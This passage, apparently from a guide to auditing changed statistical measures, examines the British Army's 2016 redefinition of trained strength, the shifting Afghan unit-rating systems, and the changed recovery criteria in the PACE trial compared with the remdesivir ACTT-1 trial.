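Both estimates imply that the new-rule count fell over the year, by 1,420 or about 1,500. This is weak evidence of a fall, because a splice takes its movement from the old series. Adding a constant to the 2015 figure, for example, necessarily reproduces the old-rule change of −1,420. Splicing is useful for drawing a continuous chart if the chart marks which part is estimated, but it cannot show how the new measure behaved before people began to record it.

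### When nobody can split the old records

An overseer can still set limits on the missing figure. Everyone who had finished both phases by December 2015 had passed Phase 1, so the new-rule count was at least 77,630. It could not have been more than the whole regular Army, 85,560. The change over the year must therefore have been between a rise of 2,740 and a fall of 5,190, a range too wide to be much use.

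If Fallon's estimate of 3,000 to 5,000 extra regulars also held in December 2015, the new-rule count was then between 80,630 and 82,630, and it fell by between 260 and 2,260 over the following year. The count could have risen only if fewer than 2,740 soldiers were between phases in 2015, about a third fewer than in 2016. That is unlikely, because the number of regulars who had not finished trade training was almost the same at both dates, and the Army had taken in more recruits in the year before December 2015 than in the year after. So the new-rule count probably fell too, although the exact size of the fall can't be determined.

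An auditor with access to personnel files could do better by checking a sample. In December 2015, 7,930 regulars were not fully trained. If their files recorded when they passed Phase 1, the auditor could use a random sample of 400 to estimate how many had passed it by then, usually to within about 400 people. This would take a clerk days rather than months, and is worth trying before anyone concludes that a figure can't be recovered.

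Failing that, the programme has to mark the break in the figures and wait. The Ministry of Defence's *Changes to the definition of trained strength for the Army* (2016), a plan released for public comment in July, warned that some twelve-month figures would not be ready until the October 2017 edition. Keeping the old count during that wait takes little work, and doing so preserved the comparison for regulars. The ministry first called the old count "trained and counting towards liability" and later simplified the name to "trade trained".

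### The reserves: a broken series and new targets

The ministry did not keep the old count for the Army Reserve, whose members are mostly part-time soldiers. It applied the new rule to both the reported strength and the target. The plan called this "much simpler", but the change left only the total of trained and untrained reservists comparable with earlier years.

That total rose by 1,580 in the year to December 2016, to 29,630. Progress in training is much harder to judge. The ministry published the last figures under the old rule in September, and they showed 23,750 trained reservists. On 1 December the new rule gave 26,330, an increase of 2,580. If the new rule added 1,800 people, as Fallon expected, the other 780 came from growth. If it added 2,500, only 80 did. For the regulars, an overseer can separate the two effects exactly because the old count continued, but for the reserves there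 is only the minister's estimate.

The ministry then revised the targets. The first and third rows of the table come from the House of Commons Defence Committee. The second row adds 1,800 to each original target, roughly the increase needed under the new rule to keep the standard the same.

| Army Reserve target for 31 March | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both phases | 22,900 | 26,100 | 30,100 |
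| Original plus 1,800 | 24,700 | 27,900 | 31,900 |
| Revised, Phase 1 only | 26,700 | 28,600 | 30,100 |

The revision made the first two targets harder, by about 2,000 and 700 reservists. This was sensible because the reserve was ahead of schedule and had already passed the original figure for March 2017. On 1 February 2017 it had 26,530 trained members, 170 short of the new figure. But the final target stayed at 30,100 even though the new definition was easier to meet. If 1,800 reservists were between training phases in 2019, the Army could have met that target with 28,300 people trained to the original standard.

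Fallon had also announced a target of 32,000 trained reservists by 2025. This is almost exactly the original target of 30,100 plus 1,800. It looks as though the ministry worked out what the old target would be under the new definition, then allowed six more years to reach it.

The ministry also dropped its annual targets for the number of people joining the reserves and said it would report growth only against targets for trained strength. The target for the Army Reserve alone was 9,270 in the financial year starting in April 2016. In the year to the end of November 2016, the reserves of all three services took in 6,880 people, a fifth fewer than the year before. The ministry had stopped reporting against a target it was on course to miss. It still published the number of people joining, so anyone who had kept the old targets could compare the two.

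### The accusation of manipulation and the committee's verdict

Nia Griffith, then Labour's defence spokeswoman, accused the government of manipulating the figures to seem on course for 30,000 reservists by 2020. She called it "pathetic", according to Forces News' *Army Accused Of 'Manipulating' Reserve Numbers*. The ministry replied that the new definition reflected a larger pool of people for national emergencies, and that Phase 1 soldiers would deploy only under proper supervision.

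The targets partly support her criticism, which was about reservists. The revised schedule made the 2019 target easier, and outsiders cannot easily tell by how much because the old count ended. But the Ministry of Defence announced the change in advance and held a public consultation in line with the code for official statistics. It later reported that nobody outside the ministry had responded. The harder interim targets also fit her explanation poorly, since a government that only wanted to look successful in 2017 could have left them unchanged.

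The accusation is weaker for regulars, because the ministry reported a shortfall that the new rule would have removed. But it gave the name "trained strength" to the larger number and a new name to the old one, so anybody who looked up "trained strength" in 2015 and again in 2017 would have found two different measures. The ministry could have avoided most of the confusion by keeping the old name for the old count and inventing a term for Phase 1 soldiers.

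In April 2017 the Defence Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, saw "logic" in counting Phase 1 soldiers who could deploy on emergency tasks within the UK. It also sought assurances that the targets for regulars and reservists, set under the two-phase rule, remained unchanged. The committee was right to ask, because the ministry could justify the new count without justifying its use against an old target.

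In its reply, which the House of Commons Defence Committee published in September 2017, the government repeated its reason for the change and promised to maintain "the overall size of the Armed Forces", but did not answer directly or mention Phase 2. The monthly statistics had already provided the assurance for regulars by comparing the old count with the requirement, but the revised schedule had already ruled it out for reservists.

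The government made a better argument for the reserve figures elsewhere in its reply. It wrote that its plans now depended on a pool of available soldiers, because in an emergency the Army could complete reservists' trade training within six weeks, subject to 180 days' notice to move. If so, a Phase 1 reservist is almost as useful as a fully trained one in a crisis that develops slowly. This is true only if the training schools could take all the Phase 1 reservists in time, and the government gave no figures to show that they could.

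### The definitions in use in 2026

The ministry still uses different definitions for the two groups. According to its glossary, updated in August 2026, the surplus or deficit of full-time soldiers is based on trade-trained strength, the pre-2016 definition. The Army Reserve's target of 30,100 is based on trained strength, which requires only Phase 1 training.

On 1 July 2026 the Army had 75,200 full-time soldiers under the new rule and 70,950 under the old one. The Ministry of Defence prints these figures together and uses the lower one in its headline total. Its September 2026 press release, *Military recruitment and retention continues to improve*, also uses trade-trained strength to report an increase in "fully trained" personnel.

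The Army Reserve now falls well short of its 30,100 target under either definition. In July 2026 it had 25,850 members, including those in training. The ministry's statisticians write that there has been "no formal announcement of new targets beyond 31 March 2019", which is hard to reconcile with Fallon's figure of 32,000 by 2025.

People still compare figures that cover different populations. Forces News set a total of about 73,600 soldiers beside 70,951 trade-trained ones and explained that the larger number included people still in training. The 73,600 appears to be the regular Army without its 4,420 Gurkhas, while the 70,951 includes Gurkhas and some reservists. Subtracting one from the other gives about 2,650 soldiers who had not finished trade training, but among regulars alone, 66,730 out of 73,660 had finished and 6,930 had not.

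The old count has also changed for one corps. After a review of training, the Army began to count Royal Engineers below officer rank who joined from July 2019 as trade trained once they had completed their initial trade course. The ministry warns that this may affect the trend, so comparisons between 2016 and 2026 need an adjustment for that corps, even in the series the ministry kept for continuity.

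## Checking thresholds, labels and units left out: Afghan force ratings

From 2002 to 2021 the United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghan soldiers and police to build a force that could defend the country without foreign help. Military advisers graded individual Afghan units from 2005, and the coalition reported how many had reached each grade. The coalition replaced whole sets of grades several times, whereas Britain's Ministry of Defence had changed one threshold and kept the old count of regulars alongside the new one. To tell whether Afghan units improved, an overseer has to compare what each grade required before and after a change, and then check which units had a grade at all.

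The coalition was the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF). Much of the evidence about its ratings of Afghan forces comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which audited American spending there.

### Four systems in ten years

The dates and grades in this table come from SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023).

| System | In use | Top grade | Lower grades |
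|---|---|---|---|
| Capability Milestones | July 2005 – April 2010 | CM1 | CM2, CM3, CM4 |
| Commander's Unit Assessment Tool | April 2010 – July 2013 | Changed twice | Changed three times |
| Regional ANSF Status Report | 2013 – January 2015 | Fully capable | Capable, partially capable, developing, established |
| Monthly ANDSF Assessment Reports | From January 2015 | Sustainable | Fully capable, capable, partially capable, in development |

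The Capability Milestones had at least three standards, according to SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010), so a new standard can't be compared with a single old one. In November 2009 an order from ISAF's joint command allowed a CM1 battalion to rely on the coalition for air strikes, artillery and medical evacuation. A checklist with the same date set the threshold at more than 85% of full capability. Six weeks later, a form from western Afghanistan defined CM1 as the ability to sustain "independent" operations. A battalion that called in American aircraft could be CM1 under the order but not under the form.

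Under the Unit Assessment Tool, which replaced the milestones, Afghan units supplied figures on staff, equipment and training, and advisers then gave each unit an overall grade and 14 grades for areas such as leadership and logistics. The command dropped the tool in 2013 because senior officers found it hard to read, inconsistently applied and not useful. Its successor was meant to grade what units could do in combat, whereas the older tool had focused on whether they had the people, training and equipment.

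### Labels that moved between ranks

The command revised the tool's grades four times in sixteen months. The September 2010 revision kept the titles and changed only their colours, but the other three were more substantial.

| Rank | April 2010 | July 2010 | October 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effective with advisors | Independent | Independent | Independent with advisors |
| 2 | Effective with assistance | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors |
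| 3 | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Effective with assistance | Effective with assistance | Effective with partners |
| 4 | Barely effective | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Developing | Developing with partners |
| 5 | Ineffective | Ineffective | Established | Established |

In July 2010 the command added a new grade at the top and moved three labels down a place. A battalion rated "effective with advisors" in both May and August of that year therefore dropped from the first rank to the second. The same thing happened in January 2015, when "sustainable" was added above "fully capable". Anyone comparing grades across either date has to decide whether to follow the label or the rank, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

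The choice affects one of the best-known examples of a stricter standard. From April 2010, a police unit could reach the third rank for training only if more than 33% of its people had basic training. From July, the minimum was 50%. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) lists this as an increase in the threshold, which is correct by rank. But the third rank's name had also changed, from "dependent on coalition forces for success" to "effective with assistance". If the fourth rank, which took over the old name, also took over the 33% threshold, a police unit with 40% of its people trained would have dropped a rank in July but kept the same name for its rating.

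In October 2010 the grade "ineffective" was renamed "established". SIGAR complained in 2023 that this removed the only grade that would have reflected badly on a unit. Its 2014 audit had found that the standards behind the overall grades stayed broadly the same from one revision to the next, so only the label may have changed. Even so, a member of Congress who saw a few units listed as "established" would have been unlikely to guess that it was the bottom grade.

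### The top grade in August 2011

The revision that caused a public argument came in August 2011, when the top rating changed from "independent" to "independent with advisors". *Afghanistan Security* (Johnson and Pickup, 2012), GAO testimony to Congress, describes the difference. A top-rated unit could previously plan, carry out and sustain its full range of missions without coalition help. Under the new grade it could still do its mission, but it could call for coalition forces when necessary. The minimum for staff and equipment also fell, from 85% of the authorised level to 75%.

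For a battalion with 800 authorised posts, the minimum fell from 680 soldiers to 600. A battalion with 640 soldiers would have failed in July 2011 and passed in September.

In April 2012 the Defense Department reported that 15 of 219 army units and 39 of 435 police units had the top grade, and that these numbers had gone up. The Department attributed the increase partly to the new definitions and the removal of some requirements for validating units. Johnson and Pickup repeated this explanation, and Reuters' *Lowering standards helped give positive image of ASF* (2012) presented the link between the lower standards and the increase as the watchdog's finding. The link is harder to dismiss because the Department itself made it.

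"Partly" could mean two of those 54 units or fifty. To find out, someone would have to check the units' records and count those that had between 75% and 85% of their staff or equipment, and those that had skipped validation. Only officials and cleared auditors could have done this, because the assessments of individual units were classified.

The Department defended the new title, saying it reflected the changing relationship between foreign and Afghan troops. An anonymous defence official called the standards "more realistic, but not less rigorous". The command later told SIGAR that it had revised the grades because ratings had become inflated and advisers did not properly understand how the grades differed.

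The official's claim is wrong about staff and equipment, since 75% is a less demanding minimum than 85%, and lowering the minimum could not have corrected inflated ratings. His case is stronger on independence. SIGAR compared the old and new standards line by line and concluded that they hardly changed overall. If that is right, units that relied on coalition aircraft and helicopters may already have received the old "independent" grade, and "independent with advisors" would be a more accurate name for the same grade.

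GAO and SIGAR disagree less than they seem to, because SIGAR also found that the equipment threshold for the second rank had fallen, from above 85% to at least 75%. If both accounts are right, equipment did almost nothing to separate the top two ranks before or after the change. The stricter rule on police training doesn't offset this, because it applied to a different rank, came thirteen months earlier and covered only the police.

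Who is counted towards a threshold can matter more than the level at which it is set. Under the Capability Milestones, staffing grades depended on how many soldiers the army had assigned to a unit. In March 2010 one battalion in southern Afghanistan had 796 authorised posts and 795 soldiers assigned, so it received the top grade for personnel. Only 469 of those soldiers were present for duty, and counting them instead would have lowered the battalion two grades, to CM3. Lowering a threshold from 85% to 75% is a small change by comparison.

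### Units without a grade

Advisers could not assess every unit, and the coalition handled the gaps inconsistently. In reports to Congress before April 2010, the Defense Department counted unassessed police units as CM4, the lowest grade. It listed as many as 559 police units this way, while in March 2010 advisers were assessing only 229. In the coalition's own summaries, staff sometimes carried a unit's old grade forward when a report failed to arrive, in some cases for four months. In December 2009, 44% of the police reports were missing.

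The police district of Baghlan-e Jadid, in northern Afghanistan, shows how an old grade can hide a decline. It held a CM1 grade for nine months and graduated from its training programme in June 2009, after which the advisers left and nobody assessed it again. In March 2010 the summary still listed it as CM1. When SIGAR asked to visit, American police advisers in the region replied that the district was not secure. An official at the joint command thought its police force had "withered away to the point that it barely functions".

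SIGAR recommended a separate category for units that nobody had assessed, and the Unit Assessment Tool had one. This was an improvement because it lets an overseer calculate coverage, the share of units requiring assessment that receive it. The first four rows below are SIGAR's counts, or sums of them, for the first and last rounds it published. The percentages are calculated from those rows.

| | Police, Jan–Apr 2012 | Police, Apr–Jul 2013 | Army, Jan–Apr 2012 | Army, Apr–Jul 2013 |
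|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated | 65 | 64 | 20 | 93 |
| Lower grades | 277 | 52 | 180 | 102 |
| Not assessed | 24 | 401 | 4 | 121 |
| All units | 366 | 517 | 204 | 316 |
| Coverage | 93% | 22% | 98% | 62% |
| Top-rated share of assessed units | 19% | 55% | 10% | 48% |
| Top-rated share of all units | 18% | 12% | 10% | 29% |
| Share if every unassessed unit deserved the top grade | 24% | 90% | 12% | 68% |

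The number of top-rated police units hardly changed, but their share of assessed units nearly tripled, from a fifth to more than half, because the number of assessed units with lower grades fell from 277 to 52. An official could have correctly reported that increase, and a critic could have replied, also correctly, that the top-rated share of the whole force had fallen by a third.

Each of them has made an assumption about the 401 missing units. To quote 55% as a figure for the whole force is to assume that the missing units resemble the assessed ones. To quote 12% is to assume that none of them would have earned the top grade. Without an assumption of that kind, the data give only a range:

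**lowest possible share = top-rated ÷ all units**

**highest possible share = (top-rated + unassessed) ÷ all units**

The share of police units that deserved the top grade was 18–24% in early 2012 and 12–90% in mid-2013. The second range contains the first, so the share may have risen or fallen. It fell if fewer than 28 (7%) of the 401 units unassessed in 2013 deserved the top grade, and rose if 62 or more (15%) did. Between those numbers, the answer depends on how many of the 24 units unassessed in 2012 deserved it.

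The army's figures are much more informative. The lowest possible share in 2013 was 29%, and the highest possible share in 2012 was 12%. Even if all 121 unassessed units were hopeless, the share with top-grade performance, as advisers judged it, went up. The same written definition applied throughout, so the August 2011 revision can't explain the rise either. That leaves better units or more generous advisers, and the counts cannot separate the two. (New advisers tended to grade lower than the people they replaced, which is a form of drift.)

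### Why so many units had no grade

SIGAR attributed the growth in unassessed units to the withdrawal of coalition troops. This fits the police, where advisers assessed 226 fewer units at the end than at the start. It fits the army less well, because advisers assessed 200 army units in early 2012 and 195 in mid-2013, while the list of units grew by 112. Most of the army's fall in coverage therefore came from the longer list, though having fewer advisers may still be why nobody assessed the added units.

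It is hard to say whether the missing units were better or worse than the others. The command wanted to move its advisers from units that no longer needed help to units that did, which would leave the strongest units ungraded. But advisers also stayed away from dangerous places, where the police were under the most pressure. Baghlan-e Jadid had been one of the strong units when its advisers left.

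Random spot checks would have narrowed the range a great deal. If advisers had visited 60 of the 401 police units and found that six deserved the top grade, the best estimate for the whole force would have been about 20%, give or take six percentage points. When SIGAR finished its audit, ISAF was considering spot assessments as a future option, but some of the chosen units would have been too dangerous to reach.

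The starting date matters too. SIGAR's first round has 65 top-rated police units, but the Defense Department's report of April 2012, which probably used an earlier round, has 39. The mid-2013 count was 64, which is 25 more than the Department's figure but one fewer than SIGAR's. The four rounds between SIGAR's first and mid-2013 gave 49, 71, 43 and 57. The count varies too much from round to round for a comparison of two dates to support a claim of either improvement or decline.

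### A top grade that cost a unit its support

Under the Capability Milestones, once an army battalion reached CM1, the top grade, the coalition cut its advisers to a minimum. It eventually withdrew advisers from police units altogether. The advisers had brought protection, supplies, money and prestige. According to the coalition team that validated army ratings, Afghan units feared that the top grade meant "you're on your own".

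SIGAR concluded in 2010 that this discouraged units from improving. In its 2014 audit it described a slightly different problem, that units had a reason to understate their capability. Understatement makes the published figure too low, but if units stop trying to improve, the figure may be accurate while the programme fails. An overseer who sees few top-rated units needs to know which problem is present, because the training needs to change only if units have stopped trying.

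Other flaws in the system also raised grades. Half of the factors in an army rating, and 70% of those on the police checklist, were counts of people, training and equipment. The police in Bati Kot, a CM1 district in the east, had ten vehicles but only three people who could drive them. High grades often did not last. In the twelve months from February 2009, 20 of the 51 army battalions that had held CM1 lost it, as did 22 of the 31 police districts. Many of those units may never have met the CM1 standard, or may have weakened when the help stopped.

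The incentive also complicates the argument about 2011. Afghan commanders may have minded a grade called "independent with advisors" less, because it sounds much less like a threat to take their advisers away. If so, some units could have moved up with no change in ability, even where the standard stayed the same. This is a guess, and the command's own account suggests otherwise, since the command expected the new grades to help it decide which units could do without advisers.

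### Goals that changed at the ministries

The coalition also advised the Afghan defence and interior ministries, which supplied and paid the units. In April 2012, as the number of top-rated units rose, the Defense Department assessed the interior ministry as needing significant coalition help, the same grade as in 2009. The defence ministry still needed some help, as it had in October 2010. These grades were an early warning that even a top-rated battalion depended on both the coalition and a ministry that could not yet manage alone. At all 18 army and police units that SIGAR visited in 2010, advisers had described supply as a severe problem.

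From 2015, advisers at the ministries worked towards lists of intermediate goals and recorded how close each was to completion. In 2015, 96% of the defence ministry's goals and 86% of the interior ministry's changed, according to SIGAR's *Afghanistan National Defense and Security Forces* (2018). In 2016, 28% and 58% changed. The official who kept the lists told SIGAR that they were "living documents".

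This is a fair description of a new mission in its first months, when most of the defence ministry's changes happened. It is less convincing for the interior ministry, where nearly half the goals changed in each half of 2016. Planning documents can change, but a percentage that measures progress has to be calculated against a fixed set of goals.

An overseer can sometimes still make a comparison by using only the goals that stayed the same. This would have left 4% of the defence ministry's goals in 2015 and 72% in 2016. The 2016 share would have been enough for a reasonable judgement, as long as officials had not dropped the hardest goals.

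In autumn 2017 the mission replaced percentages with a yes or no for each task and a target date. It claimed that this removed "all of the subjectivity", but an adviser still has to judge whether the ministry has done the task. The dates make it easier to see when a task is late, but a task that is nine-tenths finished now scores the same as one that nobody has begun. SIGAR's main objection was that, after all these changes, there was no baseline for measuring progress.

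### Fewer grades, then secret ones

The Regional ANSF Status Report, introduced in 2013, graded whole brigades and regional police headquarters. An Afghan brigade usually had about six battalions of some 800 soldiers each, so one grade could now cover two good battalions and four poor ones. But advisers would assess the same units every month, which officials at the command argued would make trends easier to see. Their wish for a fixed list is understandable given the police figures for 2012 and 2013.

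Outsiders had little time to find out whether it worked. The Center for Public Integrity (2014), an American investigative news organisation, reported that on 3 October 2014 the command told SIGAR the ratings were now fully classified. Parts of them had been public for nine years. John Sopko, who ran SIGAR, called the decision "inexplicable", and ISAF's press office did not answer a request for an explanation.

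As with the equipment tables in Iraq, publishing a list of weak units would have helped the enemy. This risk is a much weaker reason to hide a national total, which doesn't identify any brigade. Yet the command classified the total more highly than the sections on the forces' capabilities.

Stuart Bowen, the former special inspector general for Iraq, told the Center that the American command there never classified its assessments. This can only be true of the summaries, since the assessments of individual Iraqi units were classified. Individual grades in Afghanistan had also been secret, but the public had access to the totals until 2014.

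The last public ratings of the police worsened in several categories. The number of regional police components rated "fully capable" in training fell from five of 18 in April 2014 to two in July. The Center for Public Integrity thought so sharp a drop might mean the method had changed. Once the ratings were secret, outsiders could not check whether the police had declined or the advisers had begun to grade them differently. The secrecy followed bad police results, which looks suspicious, but the timing alone proves little because the army's brigades were improving over the same months.

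### What the collapse of 2021 says about the ratings

In August 2021 the Afghan forces collapsed and the Taliban took the country. The collapse does not by itself prove that the ratings had been false all along.

SIGAR is more careful about causes. It lists six short-term factors, beginning with the decision of two American presidents to withdraw, and eight long-term ones, of which poor assessment is the fourth. The United States carried out 7,423 air strikes in 2019 and sharply reduced them after its 2020 agreement with the Taliban. In May 2021 it withdrew the contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft. Morale fell, the Afghan president kept replacing commanders, and soldiers ran short of food and ammunition.

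SIGAR is scathing about the rating systems, arguing that constant revisions made long-term tracking impossible, that the systems missed leadership, morale and corruption, and that they became a tool for creating "the illusion of progress". Some of this goes too far. SIGAR's own 2014 audit had described how advisers had to comment on leadership and morale, so the assessments did cover both, even if the comments were often thin. SIGAR also gives "independent with advisors" as the top grade in April 2010, although its own chart shows "effective with advisors" for that month and plain "independent" for the thirteen months from July. The Defense Department, which had refused to let its staff talk to SIGAR, later acknowledged "important insights" in the report but disputed some of its conclusions.

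The collapse is good evidence that the top grade measured something different from the goal. The goal was a force that could fight alone, but from 2011 the top grade described a force that could fight with advisers and call for help. In 2021 the advisers and most of the help had gone, so a unit could have deserved the top grade and still have collapsed. The collapse therefore does not show that advisers graded dishonestly or that the 75% threshold did any harm.

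To blame the collapse on the ratings, one would need to show that the ratings were too high, that the people in charge believed them, and that better ratings would have changed a decision. There is decent evidence that they were too high, at least before 2010, but the other two claims are doubtful. American planners did not expect the Afghan air force to support itself until 2030 at the earliest, so they knew about the most serious dependency without the unit grades. James Mattis, a general who later became Secretary of Defense, told SIGAR that "strategy, more than metrics, drove things".

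Officials with access to the classified records could test part of this by comparing each unit's last grade with how long it held out in 2021. If highly rated units lasted no longer than the rest, the grades were probably poor measures of fighting ability. The test would be rough, because many districts changed hands through negotiated surrenders, and a garrison that gave up after its neighbours had made a deal may have been able to fight.

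## Judging the reason and timing of a change

The coalition command in Afghanistan said that it had revised its unit grades because ratings had become inflated, yet its 2011 revision lowered the minimum for staff and equipment. A reason that doesn't fit the change is easy to reject. Most stated reasons fit better than that one, and an overseer then needs other ways to decide whether the reason explains the change. Four questions help:

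1. Did the people responsible decide before they knew the results?
2. Did they have a stake in those results?
3. Would their reason still hold if the results had been good?
4. If they changed several things, did every change help the programme?

Clinical trials have the most developed rules on when and why investigators may change a measure. In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the groups. Before the trial, they write a protocol that lists the outcomes they will measure, and they usually name one as the primary outcome, the main test of the treatment. They choose it in advance because a useless treatment can look effective on some outcomes by chance. If that risk is 5% for each of ten independent outcomes, the risk that it happens on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Investigators who choose their primary outcome after seeing the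 results can pick an outcome that looks good only by chance.

### Two definitions of recovery in the PACE trial

The British PACE trial compared treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, a disabling illness of unknown cause. It assigned 641 patients to four groups. All four groups received specialist medical care, and three also received a therapy: cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT), graded exercise therapy (GET) or adaptive pacing, which taught patients to stay within their available energy.

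Recovery after 52 weeks was a secondary outcome of the PACE trial. *Protocol for the PACE trial* (White, Sharpe and colleagues, 2007) required patients to meet four criteria to count as recovered. The investigators used looser criteria when they published the results in *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013).

| Criterion | Protocol, 2007 | Results, 2013 |
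|---|---|---|
| Physical function (0–100, higher is better) | 85 or more | 60 or more |
| Fatigue questionnaire (11 questions) | Worse than usual on 3 or fewer | Total of 18 or less out of 33 |
| Patient's rating of overall health | "Very much better" | "Very much better" or "much better" |
| Diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | No longer meets the Oxford definition, which the trial used for entry |

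To enter the trial, a patient needed a physical function score of 65 or less. A patient who entered with a score of 60 or 65 therefore already met the physical function criterion later used to define recovery. A patient whose score fell from 65 to 60 during treatment would still have met it.

The other criteria closed part of this gap. A patient who scored 60 and still had the fatigue needed for entry, with "worse than usual" answers to at least six questions, would normally still have met the Oxford definition and so would not have counted as recovered. But the 2013 definition could count a patient as recovered if their physical function worsened from 65 to 60, their "worse than usual" answers fell from six to five, and they felt "much better" overall.

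### Recovery rates under each definition

The investigators did not publish recovery rates under the protocol's definition. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues calculated them in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018), using data released after a freedom of information request. The table leaves out patients with missing data, and its last row is calculated by subtraction.

| Share recovered | CBT | GET | Medical care alone |
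|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol definition | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| 2013 definition | 22% | 22% | 7% |
| Effect of the new definition | +14 points | +17 points | +4 points |

When Wilshire and colleagues counted patients with missing data as not recovered, the recovery rates under the protocol's definition were 7%, 4% and 3%. They had data for only one of the three definitions of the illness, but estimated that the other two would have removed at most three more patients from each therapy group.

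The new definition raised the rate in every group, but much more in the therapy groups. CBT's advantage over medical care alone grew from 5 percentage points to 15, and GET's from 2 to 15. The differences were statistically significant under the 2013 definition but not under the protocol's.

### Testing the investigators' reasons

White and colleagues wrote that they changed the thresholds before the analysis, but gave no date. They changed the fatigue threshold in response to a study published in 2010, after the trial had finished collecting data. The main results came out in 2011 and the recovery paper in January 2013. Wilshire and colleagues put the change more than a year after the trial ended. If so, the investigators may already have known how each group had scored on fatigue and physical function, two of the four criteria for recovery. In that case, their statement could still be true,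 but changing the thresholds before analysing recovery would have done little to prevent bias.

Three of the trial's investigators defended it in Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*. They reported that independent committees had approved the changes to the primary outcomes before anyone analysed the data, and that a review by Britain's Health Research Authority had confirmed this. For the recovery definitions, they claimed only to have specified them before the analysis. The trial's statistical plan, Walwyn, Potts and colleagues (2013), *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise*, appeared ten months after the recovery paper. Investigators can write a plan long before they publish it, but publishing it that late doesn't help outsiders check when the definitions were set.

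The second test is less informative here because both sides had a stake. In their reply, *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) argue that the investigators began with a firm belief that psychological treatment could reverse the illness. Wilshire and Kindlon say they themselves began as sceptics, and Kindlon belongs to a patients' association. There is some evidence that interests matter in general. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which gives guidance on reporting trials, cites a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive result were about three times as high when an author had a financial tie. But it treats a conflict of interest as a risk rather than proof of wrongdoing, and a strong opinion is harder to classify than a shareholding.

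The third test separates the investigators' reasons from one another. The one for the fatigue threshold is the best. The old threshold came from a small study in primary care, and the 2010 study was much larger, so there was new information from outside the trial. (One of its two authors was also a PACE investigator.)

The reason for lowering the physical function threshold is weaker. White and colleagues explained that about half of the working-age population would fail to reach 85. They took the average score for English adults, 84, and subtracted one standard deviation, 24, to get 60. But the protocol had already given the population average as about 85, so their first point was not new. The protocol had also put the point one standard deviation below the average at 70. Wilshire and colleagues also object that the later reference sample included elderly and chronically ill people. They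 found that a patient could meet the old threshold and still be in the bottom tenth of working-age people with no long-term illness. The trial's patients were 38 years old on average, so healthy people of working age seem the better comparison.

The investigators accepted "much better" because they thought it represented the process of recovery. The protocol had counted that answer as a good outcome but reserved recovery for "very much better". That distinction was reasonable, because someone who is still recovering has not yet recovered.

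The investigators also defended the new thresholds by noting that only 7% of patients had recovered with medical care alone, which matched the median in a review of untreated patients. But recovery rates in that review ranged from 0% to 48%, so the 3% found under the protocol's definition would have fitted too. Sharpe and colleagues also said they preferred the later definitions because the rates agreed better with other research and their clinical experience. This fails the third test, because nobody would have given that reason if the original criteria had produced a recovery rate of 22%.

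The investigators have a stronger argument about sensitivity. Rates of 8%, 5% and 3% mean roughly a dozen, seven and five people, and differences that small will rarely be statistically significant even if they are real. The reanalysis therefore doesn't prove that the therapies had no effect on recovery. The investigators could have dealt with this by publishing both sets of rates and explaining why the stricter one was uninformative. They also argue that the relative advantage of the therapies was similar under either definition. This is roughly true for CBT, which had nearly three times the recovery rate of medical care alone under the protocol and about three times under the later definition. For GET, the ratio rose from less than two to about three.

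On the fourth test, every change made the criteria for recovery easier to meet. This is obvious for three of the criteria, but showing it for fatigue takes some arithmetic. A patient who met the old fatigue criterion had at most three "worse" answers, worth up to 3 points each, and the other eight answers were worth up to 1 point each. The total could not exceed 17, so that patient also met the new limit of 18. The new definition could therefore only add recoveries, whatever the data.

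The case against the trial's primary outcome is weaker. The protocol counted how many patients improved on both fatigue and physical function, but the investigators later compared average scores. Using the protocol's definition, Wilshire and colleagues found improvement rates of 20% for CBT, 21% for GET and 10% for medical care alone, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.010 for the two therapies. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good.) They corrected for six planned comparisons, which lowered the cut-off for significance from 0.05 to 0.008, so neither result was significant. Sharpe and colleagues think a correction for two comparisons is appropriate, which gives a cut-off of 0.025 and makes both results significant. The protocol specified a cut-off of 0.05 with no correction, and Wilshire and colleagues took their correction method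 from the later statistical plan.

So the redefinition of recovery probably turned an unimpressive result into a good one, while the therapies' effect on improvement depends much less on which document one follows. This does not establish that the investigators changed the recovery criteria to get a better number. They may have sincerely come to believe that the old criteria were too strict.

### A change made without sight of the results

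In February 2020 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases began ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir in hospital patients with Covid-19. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which patients were receiving the drug and which a placebo. The original primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, on an eight-point scale. During the trial it became the number of days until recovery, up to day 29.

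Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues (2020) report in *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* that the trial's statisticians proposed the change on 22 March, when 72 of the eventual 1,062 patients had enrolled. The statisticians did not know who was receiving the drug and had no data on outcomes. They proposed the change because evidence from outside the trial indicated that the illness could last longer than expected, so measuring outcomes on a single fixed day might be too early. The investigators made the amendment final on 2 April, before any interim results existed.

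This change passes the first and third tests. The second hardly matters, because people who can't see the results can't choose a measure to make them look better. The public registry didn't show the change until mid-April, about two weeks before officials announced that the drug worked, so anyone who looked only at the registry had reason to be suspicious. An overseer should ask for the date of the decision as well as the date of publication.

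The investigators also kept the original outcome, patients' condition on day 15, and reported it as the main secondary one. Patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 on placebo, and were in better condition on day 15. The drug would therefore have succeeded under either definition. For PACE, outsiders needed a freedom of information request to compare recovery under the original and revised definitions.

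### Outcomes switched without disclosure

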